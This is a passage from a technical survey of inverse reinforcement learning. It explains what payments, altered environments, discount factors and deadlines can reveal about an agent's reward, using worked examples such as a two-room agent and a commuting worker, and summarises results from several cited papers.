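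*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) is a precedent for using known rewards to identify unknown ones. In its setting, a learner watches the same human in a series of tasks. The results include identification guarantees for a learner that can choose the tasks' rewards but has to work in a fixed environment.

### What a cap on payments hides

So far the payments could be of any size. In practice their size is limited, so the experimenter cannot distinguish some rewards that could be distinguished with unlimited payments.

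Suppose payments in the two-room example must lie between 0 and 3 per step. If the agent's rewards are ten times the original, going to B and staying there is worth at least 10 from A, while staying in A is worth at most 6. No permitted payment can make it leave B either. If its rewards are twenty times the original, it is even less willing to change. The agent follows the same policy under every permitted payment in both cases, so the experimenter cannot tell them apart. The same is true of any two multiples above 6, so the experiment gives only a lower limit on the scale of the rewards. An upper limit must come from another source, such as the bound on rewards that Zhang and Parkes assume.

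With a higher cap, the experimenter could offer 7.5 for staying in A. The agent with the smaller rewards would accept, because its switching point is 5, and the other would refuse, because its switching point is 10. An experimenter who could fine the agent up to 3 as well as pay it up to 3 could also separate the two, by paying 3 for staying in A and fining 3 for everything else, because the total difference of 6 is between the two switching points.

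Payments between 0 and c can change the difference in value between two policies by at most c/(1 − γ), the value of receiving c at every step. If all of an agent's margins are larger than this, no permitted payment will affect its behaviour. The limit is 2c when γ is 0.5 and 100c when γ is 0.99, because a more patient agent gives more weight to future payments.

Paying for several actions at once can let an experimenter measure larger losses under the same cap. Suppose the original agent also loses an unknown amount whenever it leaves B, which the experimenter wants to measure. Paying up to 3 for leaving B can reveal a loss of up to 1.5, since the other 1.5 is needed to overcome the agent's preference for staying. If the experimenter also pays 3 for staying in A, leaving B becomes more attractive, and they can measure a loss of up to 4.

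### Rewards that depend only on the state

An experimenter who knows that the reward depends only on the state can often identify it up to an added constant. Two such rewards are indistinguishable only if they differ by a shaping that is also the same for every action. The shaping is φ(s) − γE[φ(s′)], and only the second term can vary with the action. It is the same for all actions exactly when

(P_a − P_b)φ = 0 for all actions a and b,

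where P_a is the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a. A constant φ always meets this condition and adds a constant to the reward. If no other φ meets it, payments identify the reward up to an added constant. If some non-constant φ does, it produces a second state-only reward that differs from the first by more than a constant and that no payment can rule out.

The experimenter can reach this limit without paying for specific actions. If the candidate rewards R and R′ both depend only on the state, so does the payment −(R + R′)/2 that separates them.

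Cao and colleagues derive the same condition for softmax agents that receive no payments. When transitions are deterministic, they give a simple test. Two states are linked if the agent can go to either of them from the same state, and states linked to the same state are also linked to each other. The condition holds if and only if all states are linked. In the two-room example, the agent can go from A to either room, so the rooms are linked.

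The condition can fail even when the agent has real choices. Suppose a worker goes from home to the office, either directly or by way of a café, and then goes home again. The office and the café are linked because the worker can go to either from home. But home is not linked to anything, because the worker can reach it only from the office and can go nowhere else from there.

Raising the reward of being at home by 1 and lowering the reward of being at the office by γ would not affect the worker's choices. Every visit to the office is followed by a return home, where the extra 1, discounted by one step, is worth γ, so the two changes cancel. Payments can show how much the worker would give up to stop at the café, but not how much they prefer home to the office. If they could also choose to stay at home, all three places would be linked and payments could reveal that preference too.

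*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. One state is worth 10 more than all the others, but the agent can do nothing to reach it more often, so it behaves just like an agent that values all states equally. Here P_a and P_b are the same, so every φ meets the condition, and paying the agent for being in particular states would have no effect on its behavior.

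### Agents with a deadline

Kim and colleagues also show that a reward on states and actions can be identified up to an added constant without any payments, which seems to contradict the limit above. The difference is that their agent acts for a known, finite number of steps. If it stops after T steps, shaping changes its total by

φ(s₀) − γᵀφ(s_T).

The second term shrinks to zero when there is no deadline. If there is one, the agent can influence its final state s_T, so shaping can change its behaviour.

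The two-room agents differ in this way when they are in A with one step left. The original agent has no time to collect anything in B, so it is indifferent between staying and moving. The rival gets its reward for the move itself, so it still prefers to move. If both were softmax agents with a temperature of 1, the original would move 50% of the time and the rival 73%.

Kim and colleagues study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for varied choices, in environments where transitions are certain. The probability of each path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so an observer can compare the total rewards of any two paths from the same starting state. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means the observer can also work out the reward of each step, up to an added constant. This depends on whether the paths are varied enough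 to solve for the individual rewards.

If the agent can get from any state and action to any other, the requirement is that the lengths of all possible loops have no common factor greater than one and that the deadline is long enough. A single state where the agent can stay put satisfies the loop condition, because it creates a loop of length one. Kim and colleagues give a test whose running time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions.

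The worker's two loops have lengths 2 and 3, so a deadline would reveal how the worker compares home with the office, which payments could not. Cao and colleagues show that seven steps are enough in an example network of the same shape. They extend the result to random transitions, provided the agent has enough different actions in each state.

Payments can extend this result to a perfectly rational agent with a deadline. If the experimenter offers a payment of −(R + R′)/2, agents with rewards R and R′ can follow the same policy only if all paths from the same start have the same total under R′ − R. If the environment passes the test on loops and the deadline is long enough, these totals are equal only when R and R′ differ by a constant.

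Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values should design a maze where the mouse can stay still. This advice works only if the mouse knows when the trial will end and plans for it. If the mouse behaves as though the trial will go on forever, the shaping ambiguity returns.

### Softmax agents

A softmax agent reveals its margins without being paid. For the version that earns a bonus for varied choices, Cao and colleagues prove the formula given earlier, which has one candidate reward for each choice of the values v(s):

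R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

In state s, the agent chooses action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), where V is its value including the bonus. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the formula with v = V. This proves one direction, that every candidate reward has this form.

The other direction is to show that any v is possible. Start with the reward in the formula and compute its true value function V. Let g(s) be the error (V(s) − v(s))/λ. The equation for V then becomes

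exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)]).

The right side is a weighted average, so g(s) lies between γ times the smallest error and γ times the largest. Because γ is less than 1, the smallest error can't be negative and the largest can't be positive. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the agent's policy is π.

If the experimenter knows the temperature, payments add no information after one observation without payment. The candidate rewards that remain differ only by shaping, and they all imply the same response to any payment. The experimenter can therefore compute the new policy before making the offer by adding the payment to any one of them.

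For example, in the two rooms, the softmax agent with a temperature of 1 moves out of A 62% of the time and stays in B 82% of the time. If the experimenter pays 1 for staying in A, both the original and the rival reward imply that these figures will fall to 27% and 73%. The experimenter would therefore learn nothing new about the agent's reward from seeing this change.

This assumes the experimenter knows the exact probabilities, which would take unlimited data. With limited data, payments can still help by making rare choices more common. A softmax agent that loses an extra 100 for leaving B would leave about once in 10⁴⁴ chances, which is too rare to measure. Paying it 100 for leaving cancels the loss, and the agent then leaves about 18% of the time.

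### When the temperature is unknown

If the temperature is unknown, a single policy does not reveal the scale of the reward, because an agent with twice the rewards and twice the temperature makes the same choices with the same frequencies.

The temperature will probably be unknown. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists explain apparently random choices by assuming that the person sees things the observer does not. The person may be choosing optimally each time, but for reasons that vary from day to day. On this view, the temperature reflects how much these hidden reasons matter, which the observer cannot measure directly.

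One payment is enough to find it. Let π₀ be the policy without the payment and π₁ the policy with it. By the formula for candidate rewards, R equals λ log π₀ plus a shaping, and R + Δ equals λ log π₁ plus another shaping. Subtracting gives

Δ = λ(log π₁ − log π₀) + a shaping.

Any payment Δ that is not a shaping determines the temperature, and with it the scale of the reward. If two different temperatures both satisfied this equation, subtracting one version from the other would show that log π₁ − log π₀ is a shaping, so Δ would be one too.

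The agent would not react to a payment that is a shaping, so such a payment would be wasted. One example is paying the same amount for everything. Another is paying 1 for leaving A while charging 1 for staying in B and 2 for leaving B, which turns the original reward into the rival reward.

In the two-room example, the figures of 62% and 82% fit both an agent with the original reward and a temperature of 1 and an agent with twice that reward and a temperature of 2. When the experimenter pays 1 for staying in A, the first agent leaves A 27% of the time, as before, while the second leaves 50% of the time.

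The response in B then tests the model. If the agent moves out of A 27% of the time, the temperature must be 1, so the agent should stay in B 73% of the time. If it stays 82% of the time instead, no temperature fits both figures, so the agent is not a softmax agent of the assumed kind. In general, the first payment provides n(k − 1) new facts, one of which determines the temperature while the rest test the model. All the new facts from later payments test it too.

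A failed test doesn't show which assumption was wrong. For instance, the agent may choose more carefully when more is at stake, or each extra unit of payment may be worth less to it than the last. The tests also can't detect every error. If the agent values all payments at half their face value, it will behave exactly as if both its rewards and its temperature were twice as large.

### How payments compare with other evidence

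Skalse and colleagues work out what many kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward, assuming unlimited data from a single environment. The table combines some of their results with the limits derived above on what payments can reveal. Its entries apply when the reward depends only on the state and action, and the data cover every state the agent can reach.

| Evidence | What it leaves undetermined |
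|---|---|
| All optimal actions, no payments | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Optimal policies under unlimited payments | Shaping |
| Softmax policy, known temperature | Shaping |
| Softmax policy, unknown temperature | Shaping and scale |
| The same, plus one payment that is not a shaping | Shaping |
| Choices between gambles over complete paths | Scale, and shaping with the same φ in all starting states |
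| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Nothing |

Payments leave the same ambiguity about an optimal agent's reward as there is about the reward of a softmax agent with a known temperature. Choices between gambles cannot determine the reward's scale, because they involve no outside quantity to compare it with. They do restrict shaping, because the person choosing can compare paths that begin in different states.

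Only the last row leaves no ambiguity, but it requires unusual data. The person must compare single steps with each other and with no step at all, and their errors must follow a softmax pattern of known strength. Skalse and colleagues note that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors.

If the reward can also depend on the next state, observing the agent's policies leaves a further ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward for reaching one state and subtracting 1 from the reward for reaching the other leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the agent makes the same choices whatever the payment.

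Skalse and colleagues show that two kinds of data are more informative together when each rules out some rewards that the other allows. But they find that most sources of data within one environment leave similar kinds of ambiguity. For example, payments to a softmax agent with a known temperature leave the same shaping undetermined as the agent's ordinary behaviour does.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

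Shaping doesn't affect many of the things an experimenter might want to know. Any remaining candidate will correctly predict how the agent responds to new payments in the same environment. It will also give the correct difference in value between any two policies from the same starting state, since shaping changes both values by the same amount. For example, forcing an agent that starts in A to stay there would lower its total value by 1 under either the original reward or the rival.

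The effects of a tax or subsidy are often of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues examined Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been one of the highest in the world. The tax had changed too little for them to estimate the effects of a lower one from past data, so they inferred people's preferences from their choices and simulated the alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could benefit most people, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

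If a tax acts as a known payment and nothing else changes, rewards that differ only by shaping predict the same response to it. They also predict the same gain or loss for a given person, because shaping changes that person's value by the same amount with and without the tax. But they can give different answers about whether a car owner is better off with the car than without it.

The two-room agents disagree in the same way about which room is better to start in. The original agent expects a total of 1 if it starts in A and 2 if it starts in B, so moving it from A to B would make it better off by 1. The rival expects 1 if it starts in A and 0 if it starts in B, because it is rewarded only for making the journey, so the same move would make it worse off by 1. Someone who wanted to help the agent would need to know which reward it has, and they could not learn this by offering any payment.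 They would have to change the environment, for example by letting the agent choose where it starts.

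## What policies in other environments add

An experimenter can tell the agent that likes being in room B from the agent that likes going there by locking the door between the rooms, so that choosing "move" in A leaves the agent in A. The experimenter also adds a reward of 0.1 each time the agent chooses "stay" in A. The agent that likes being in B gets a reward of 1 each time it stays there and nothing for leaving. Since it can no longer reach B, it stays in A for the 0.1. The agent that likes going to B still gets 1 each time it chooses "move", as long as its reward is for the action itself, so it keeps choosing "move". Without the added reward, the agent that likes being in B would be indifferent between the two actions and might also choose "move".

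No payment could separate these agents while the door was open, because the agent's choice depended on the immediate reward of an action plus the value of the place it led to, and payments measure only the sum. When the door is locked, both actions lead to the same place, so the value of that place cancels out. The payment at which the agent stops pushing then equals the difference between the two immediate rewards, which is 0 for one agent and 1 for the other. Cao and colleagues describe separating immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

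A policy from a new environment narrows the set of consistent rewards in the same way as a policy from the old one. It adds linear inequalities on the reward, computed from the new environment's transitions and discount factor.

In Amin and Singh's example grid, the agent's original policy left open whether square y was worth anything. After somebody moves the walls, the agent chooses y, which is 4 steps away, over x, which is 11 steps away. If the discount factor is 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about a fifth) as much as x.

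### An experimenter who can build any environment

Amin and Singh give an algorithm for an experimenter who can choose any transitions. It assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent is perfectly rational. It needs only two actions. If the agent has more, the experimenter makes the extra ones duplicate those two.

The algorithm starts by finding the best and worst states through pairwise contests. The experimenter pairs up the states and gives the agent two actions in each state, one that stays there and one that moves to the other state in the pair. An agent that stays in s when it could move to s′ must like s at least as much as s′, whatever its discount factor. One experiment can run all the contests in a round, because a policy specifies what the agent would do in every state. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, so log₂ d rounds are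 enough for d states. The same procedure finds the worst state.

The algorithm then uses gambles to place every other state between these two. The best and worst states become traps that the agent can never leave. In any other state s, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it gambles, then

αR_min + (1 − α)R_max ≥ R(s),

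and if it stays, the inequality is reversed. The experimenter adjusts α by binary search until the agent is close to indifferent. On a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, the reward of s is then 1 − α.

For example, suppose four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The contests identify the states worth 1 and 4 as the worst and best. In the state worth 2, the agent accepts a gamble between them with even odds, which is worth 2.5 per step on average. It refuses when the chance of the worst state rises to 3/4, and accepts again at 5/8. The search converges to a chance of 2/3, so this state's reward is 1/3 on the new scale. The experimenter can run a separate search for the state worth 3 in the same experiments.

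Finding the best and worst of d states takes about 2 log₂ d experiments, and locating the others to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) more, for a total of O(log(d/ε)). For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, that is fewer than 30 experiments.

The algorithm does not determine the reward's scale, any added constant, or whether the reward is constant. An agent with a constant reward may choose arbitrarily in every contest and gamble, and the algorithm will still return a best state with reward 1 and a worst state with reward 0. Payments can reveal both scale and indifference, as the previous section showed.

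If the reward can depend on the action, changing the transitions can leave another part of it unidentified. Suppose the agent that likes being in B also loses either 100 or 200 whenever it chooses "move" there. With a discount factor of 0.5, it can earn at most 2 in total, so it will never choose that action, wherever it leads. No set of transitions can show which penalty it faces, but adding a reward of 150 for choosing "move" could.

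Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic. For example, someone who can only build walls in a maze cannot make the agent move from one corner to another in a single step. A later section covers how to choose among a limited set of environments.

### When two environments are enough

Two environments can be enough to identify a softmax agent's reward. With n states and k actions, the policy in one environment leaves n of the reward's nk values free. The policy in a second environment adds up to n(k − 1) constraints, which is at least n if the agent has two or more actions. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies identify the reward up to an added constant if the environments differ enough in their transitions, discount factors or both.

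The proof uses their formula for the rewards that fit a softmax policy. The agent has the same reward in both environments, so for every state and action

λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)] = λ log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)].

The tilde marks the second environment. The observer knows both policies, both sets of transitions and the temperature λ. Only the value functions v and ṽ are unknown, so there are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant c to every reward raises v by c/(1 − γ) and ṽ by c/(1 − γ̃) without changing either policy. If no other degree of freedom remains, the equations determine v up to a constant, and the formula then gives the reward up to a constant.

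The equations may also have no solution. Then no single reward explains both policies, so either the agent's reward changed or the agent does not choose in the assumed way.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that is easy to check. For each action a, place the matrices I − γP_a and I − γ̃P̃_a side by side, then stack the results for all the actions. The two policies identify the reward up to an added constant if and only if

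rank = 2n − 1,

where the rank is the number of independent equations. If two environments are not enough, a third may help, and the corresponding matrix must then have rank 3n − 1.

The two-room example passes this test when the door is open in one environment and locked in the other. Let w and w̃ be changes to the two value functions that leave both policies unchanged. The equations for staying give ½w = ½w̃ in each room, so w and w̃ are equal. The equation for moving out of A gives w(A) − ½w(B) = ½w(A), so w(A) = w(B). The only possible change is therefore to add the same constant to both value functions, so the rank is 3.

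The same condition applies to a perfectly rational agent if the experimenter can make unlimited payments in both environments, because the payments in each environment identify the agent's reward up to shaping, just as a softmax policy does.

The condition does not specify how precise the observations have to be. With the door locked, the agent that likes being in B switches to staying in A at a payment of 0, and the other agent switches at 1. If the experimenter instead makes the door jam one time in ten, the environments still meet the condition, but the payments are 0.47 and 0.53, and a small measurement error could hide the difference. Cao and colleagues note that the result is stable only if the equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the policies cause only small errors in the solution.

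Errors in the transitions can also make a failing pair appear to pass, because almost any small error raises the rank of the matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for estimated transitions, which requires the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed a multiple of the estimation error. This singular value measures how far the equations are from leaving another degree of freedom.

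Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on simulated softmax agents. In 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. They also simulated a grid of 100 squares where a random move replaced the agent's move with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. This modest difference was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Both tests used the agents' exact policies, so they confirm the algebra but don't show how much data a real observer would need.

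### Changing the discount factor

Changing the discount factor γ can distinguish the two agents even if the door stays open. Suppose the experimenter gives the agent a reward of x for each step it stays in A, which is worth x/(1 − γ) if it stays forever. Going to B is worth γ/(1 − γ) to the agent that likes being in B, so that agent switches to staying in A when x exceeds γ. Going to B is worth 1 to the agent that likes the journey, so it switches when x exceeds 1 − γ. If γ is 0.5, both agents switch at x = 0.5. If γ rises to 0.9, the agent that likes being in B switches at x = 0.9 and the other at x = 0.1.

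Without the payments, perfectly rational agents can't be told apart, because both go to B and stay there at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Softmax agents can be told apart without payments because they already choose actions with different frequencies. At a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-value of leaving A under optimal play exceeds that of staying by 0.9 for the agent that likes being in B and by 0.1 for the other. If they choose by these Q-values at a temperature of 1, the first agent leaves A 71% of the time and the other 52%.

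Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors are enough if and only if every φ that satisfies (P_a − P_b)φ = 0 for all actions a and b is constant. Payments identify a state-only reward up to a constant under the same condition. If transitions are deterministic, the condition holds when all states are linked, as they are in the two rooms.

The worker in the previous section fails this test because home is not linked to the office or the café. Consider the following changes to the worker's reward:

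- add 1.45 for going from home straight to the office
- add 1 for going from home to the café
- add 0.45 for going on from the café
- subtract 1.4 for going home from the office

Starting from home, these changes add a discounted total of 1 to either route, whether the discount factor is 0.5 or 0.9. They therefore don't affect the worker's choices at either discount factor.

A third discount factor would solve the problem. For any change to the reward, the discount factors at which it affects both routes equally are the roots of a quadratic equation. A quadratic has at most two roots unless all its coefficients are zero, which happens here only when the change is a constant.

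An experimenter can't easily make an agent more patient, but can make it act less patient by ending each run at random. If every step has a probability q of being the last, the agent plans as though its discount factor were γ(1 − q) instead of γ. With γ = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the two agents would switch at 0.25 and 0.75. This works if the agent still receives the usual reward for its last step and values the ending the same wherever it happens.

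The alternative is to compare agents that already differ in patience. Cao and colleagues' theorem assumes that the two agents have the same reward, which is hard to justify for people, since a patient person and an impatient one may also want different things.

### What stays the same in every environment

Some parts of a reward have no effect on the agent's choices in any of the environments tested. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify the reward up to a constant if some part of the state changes independently of the agent. For example, a sailor may enjoy sunny days, but the sun shines equally often whatever the sailor does, so any bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to every plan.

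An example from finance is a simulated firm that decides how much to invest. Its state consists of its capital and its productivity, which fluctuates regardless of what the firm does. With two environments that differed in how much productivity fluctuates, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed. One reason is that investment affects capital in the same way in both environments, so shaping the reward by any function of capital has no effect in either.

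Assuming more about the reward can remove the ambiguity. When the firm's reward was assumed to be a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), the two policies identified it exactly. They also determined the constant, because no weighted sum of these quantities is the same in every state. However, the weights are only right if the list of quantities is complete.

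### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

An observer who only wants to predict the agent in one new environment may not have to identify the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with the observed policies leads to optimal behaviour in the new environment if and only if observing the agent's policy there would not rule out any more rewards.

The researchers illustrate this with a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The wind's direction is part of the state and the agent can't influence it, so the reward is unidentifiable. But after observing softmax agents under four different distributions of wind, the researchers could predict the optimal policy under a new one. More observations didn't narrow down the reward any further. They suspect that the number needed depends on the number of wind directions.

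Real observers have limited data, which adds a second source of error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much worse than the agent someone would do by acting on the inferred reward in a new environment, with a separate term for each source of error. The bound applies to softmax agents with a deadline, whose rewards are weighted sums of known features with a limit on the size of the weights. One term shrinks in proportion to the number of observed runs. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but had no effect in the old ones, and more data from the old environments cannot reduce it.

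One experiment compared learning from a single environment with cycling through ten that differed from each other by similar amounts. Each environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the learner saw 100 runs in total. The largest loss across 1,000 new environments was 0.18 for a reward inferred from one environment and 0.03 for a reward inferred from all ten. Copying the agent's policy from a single environment gave a loss of 0.15, so a reward inferred from one environment transferred slightly worse than the policy itself.

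Cycling through different environments did not always help. When some of the ten environments were much more alike than others, it gave a loss of 0.20, about the same as copying the policy from a single environment.

Villin and colleagues also found that a maze can be informative even when the agent can't reach any goal. If the walls block every goal but leave open space, a softmax agent moves at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. Like the locked door, the blocked maze stops distant rewards from influencing the agent, so its behavior reveals the rewards nearby.

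An observer with data from only one environment needs an assumption to choose among the rewards that fit the data. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to carry a reward to an environment with different transitions, a different discount factor or a different temperature. They first select one reward from all those that differ by shaping, by fixing the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. A common version of this assumption sets the reward of one action to zero in every state.

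In the two-room example, this choice determines which agent the observer infers. Setting the reward for "move" to zero selects the agent that likes being in B, since that agent gets nothing for choosing "move" in either room. Setting the reward for "stay" to zero selects the agent that likes going to B, since that agent gets nothing for choosing "stay" in either room. Both assumptions fit the original policy equally well, but they lead to opposite predictions about what the agent will do when the door is locked. Hao and colleagues' method reduces the effect of estimation errors on the transferred policy, but it cannot correct a wrong assumption about which reward is zero.

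### When the reward depends on the next state

So far the reward has depended on the state and the action. If it can also depend on where the action leads, locking the door no longer distinguishes every pair of candidates. Suppose the agent that likes being in B gets 1 for each step that starts and ends there, and nothing for a step that takes it out. A third agent gets 1 for actually passing from A to B and loses 2 for passing from B to A. This third agent behaves like the other two while the door is open. When the door is locked, it earns nothing for pushing, so it takes the 0.1 for staying, like the agent that likes being in B.

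| What the agent likes | Switches at, γ = 0.5 | Behind the locked door | Switches at, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in B | 0.5 | Stays | 0.9 |
| Choosing "move" in A | 0.5 | Pushes | 0.1 |
| Passing from A to B | 0.5 | Stays | 0.1 |

Changing the transitions cannot distinguish the agent that likes passing into B from the one that likes being there. Their rewards differ by φ(s) − γφ(s′) on every step, with φ(A) = 0 and φ(B) = −2. For example, a step from B to A gives one agent a reward of 0 and the other −2. These differences cancel along any path, including paths that exist only in the new environment.

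Shaping is also the only difference that can survive every payment and every change of transitions. Let D(s, a, s′) be the difference between two rewards that no such experiment can separate. As the previous section showed, every policy must then collect the same total of D from a given starting state. Choose transitions where action a keeps the agent in its current state and action b takes it from s to s′. If φ(s) is the total from staying in s forever, then

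D(s, b, s′) + γφ(s′) = φ(s).

So D is a shaping for action b, and swapping the two actions gives the same result for a.

A new discount factor γ̃ exposes the difference, because

φ(s) − γφ(s′) = [φ(s) − γ̃φ(s′)] + (γ̃ − γ)φ(s′).

The part in brackets is a shaping at the new discount factor, so it has no effect. The rest acts as an ordinary reward for arriving in s′. In the two-room example φ(B) = −2, so raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the reward by 0.8 each time the agent enters B or stays there. This 0.8 is the difference between the switching points of 0.9 and 0.1.

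Ending runs at random is not a reliable substitute here. The end of a run is another state the agent can reach, so random endings change the transitions, and the ambiguity from shaping can remain after such a change.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of this kind, inferred from a single environment, can transfer very badly to another. A softmax agent's policy stays the same under shaping, and also when reward is redistributed among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. If the transitions change in even one state, two rewards that both fit the old policy can be as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows. The same holds if the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions have no influence on the next state.

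The result holds for arbitrarily small changes because it puts no limit on the size of the reward. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and a candidate reward adds 1,000 for the first and subtracts 1,000 for the second. These cancel on average, but if the probability of the first state rises to 51%, the action is worth 20 more. If the rewards had a known limit, a small change in the environment could only change an action's expected reward by a small amount.

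### What each kind of experiment leaves open

The table shows what remains undetermined about a perfectly rational agent's reward when the agent knows about every change and its reward stays the same. Some of the results are derived above. "Payments" means unlimited payments, "transitions" means any transitions the experimenter chooses, and "discount factor" means at least two values of the discount factor. "Division among outcomes" means how an action's average reward is divided among the states it can lead to.

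The rows with payments also apply to a softmax agent with a known temperature, whether or not the experimenter pays it. If the temperature is unknown, the reward's scale also remains undetermined until the experimenter makes a payment.

| What the experimenter varies | Left open if the reward is R(s, a) | Left open if the reward is R(s, a, s′) |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Shaping | Shaping and division among outcomes |
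| Transitions | At least scale, an added constant and the size of penalties the agent always avoids | The same, and shaping |
| Discount factor | At least scale and an added constant, and usually much more | The same, and division among outcomes |
| Transitions and discount factor | At least scale, an added constant and the size of penalties the agent always avoids | At least the same |
| Payments and transitions | An added constant (two suitable environments are enough) | Shaping |
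| Payments and discount factor | An added constant, if all states are linked | The same, and division among outcomes |
| All three | An added constant | An added constant |

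## How to choose the next experiment

An experimenter can identify an agent's reward up to an added constant with enough payments and changes of environment. But payments cost money and new environments take work to build, so the choice of the next experiment matters. The best choice depends on what the experimenter can change and how they will use the inferred reward.

### Searching for a single gap

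The simplest agent has one state and a few options, like a customer who picks one of several products every week. Its choice doesn't affect its later options, so it takes the option with the highest immediate reward. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem. To measure how much the agent prefers its favourite option to another, the experimenter can use binary search to vary the payment for the other one, as in the two-room example.

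Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, use this search in a game where a principal also benefits from the agent's choices but doesn't know in advance how much it gains from each option. The principal tries to maximize its total benefit, minus its payments to the agent, over T rounds.

The agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the difference in reward between its favourite option and any other is also at most 1. Each offer halves the range of possible gaps, so in a game of T rounds, the principal knows the gap to within 1/T after log₂ T offers, rounded up. It then sets the payment at the upper end of the remaining range, plus 1/T to avoid a tie. This is at most 2/T more than necessary, so the principal overpays by no more than 2 over the whole game. With five options and 1,000 rounds, the search takes 10 offers per option, or 50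 rounds in total, and estimates each gap to within 0.002.

In the remaining rounds, the principal uses any standard bandit algorithm to find which option is worth most to it after the payment. Scheid and colleagues prove that the loss added by this search grows only with the number of options times log T. An earlier method by Dogan and colleagues had losses that grew exponentially with the number of options. Scheid and colleagues also cover a version where the available options change every round and the agent's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The loss is then at most on the order of d√T log T, and no method can do better than d√T in general.

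The search identifies the agent's rewards up to an added constant. Shaping creates no further ambiguity, because with only one state it adds the same number to every reward.

*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) studies an agent that learns its own rewards from experience and sometimes tries an arbitrary option regardless of what the principal offers. One refusal from such an agent is weak evidence of its rewards, so a binary search that relies on it could permanently exclude the true reward gap, as a single mistake can in policy teaching.

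### Asking about every state at once

A one-state agent makes one choice per round. An agent with many states reveals more, because its policy shows what it would do in each of them. The number of possible answers limits how fast any method can identify the reward.

With n states and k actions, there are kⁿ policies that always take the same action in the same state. A series of m experiments can therefore have at most k^(nm) different outcomes. Suppose the experimenter wants to measure all n(k − 1) margins, each to one part in M of its possible range. That means distinguishing M^(n(k−1)) cases, so the number of experiments must be at least

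(k − 1) log M / log k.

The minimum number of experiments does not depend on the number of states. For a precision of one part in 128, it is 7 with two actions and 13 with five.

Amin, Jiang and Singh reach this minimum for rewards that depend only on the state. In their repeated IRL problem, a person has the same unknown reward in every task, and each task adds its own known reward. For example, a driver may always care about courtesy to pedestrians, and a parking task adds a reward for getting into the space. The person plans for the sum of the two, so the known task reward works like a payment.

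In the first setting, the learner chooses the tasks. It picks a reference state and sets that state's reward to zero, which is allowed because the reward is only identifiable up to a constant. From any other state, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference state, which they can never leave. Staying shows that the state's own reward plus its task reward is at least zero, and leaving shows that the sum is at most zero.

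Suppose two states are worth 0.3 and −0.6 relative to the reference, and the learner knows only that both values lie between −1 and 1. In the first task, the learner adds no reward. The person stays in the first state and leaves the second, so the first is worth at least 0 and the second at most 0. In the next task, the learner adds −0.5 to the first state and 0.5 to the second. The person now leaves both, so the first is worth at most 0.5 and the second at most −0.5. Each task halves the range of possible values for every state.

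After log₂(1/ε) tasks, rounded up, the learner knows every state's reward to within ε, up to the one added constant. For a precision of 0.01, that takes 7 tasks. The unrestricted experimenter in the previous section, who could only change transitions, needed up to 30 experiments for a thousand states and still didn't learn the reward's scale.

### Choosing from a limited set of environments

An experimenter may have only a limited set of environments to choose from, such as mazes with movable walls. Amin and Singh give a greedy rule for this case, which means that it looks only one experiment ahead:

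1. For each available environment, consider every policy the agent might follow there, given the rewards that are still in the consistent set.
2. For each of these policies, compute how much of the set's volume it would rule out.
3. Score the environment by the smallest of these amounts, because the agent may happen to follow the least informative policy.
4. Run the environment with the highest score, observe the agent, shrink the consistent set and start again.

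Each environment divides the consistent set into regions, one for each policy. The rule is to choose the environment whose largest region is smallest.

The same rule works for payments, since they also divide the consistent set. In the two-room example with rewards between 0 and 2, the first consistent set is a triangle in which the gap ranges from 0 to 2. A binary search on the gap would start by offering 1 for each step in room A. The greedy rule starts at 0.59 because that payment divides the triangle's area in half. This is below 1 because more of the area has a small gap than a large one.

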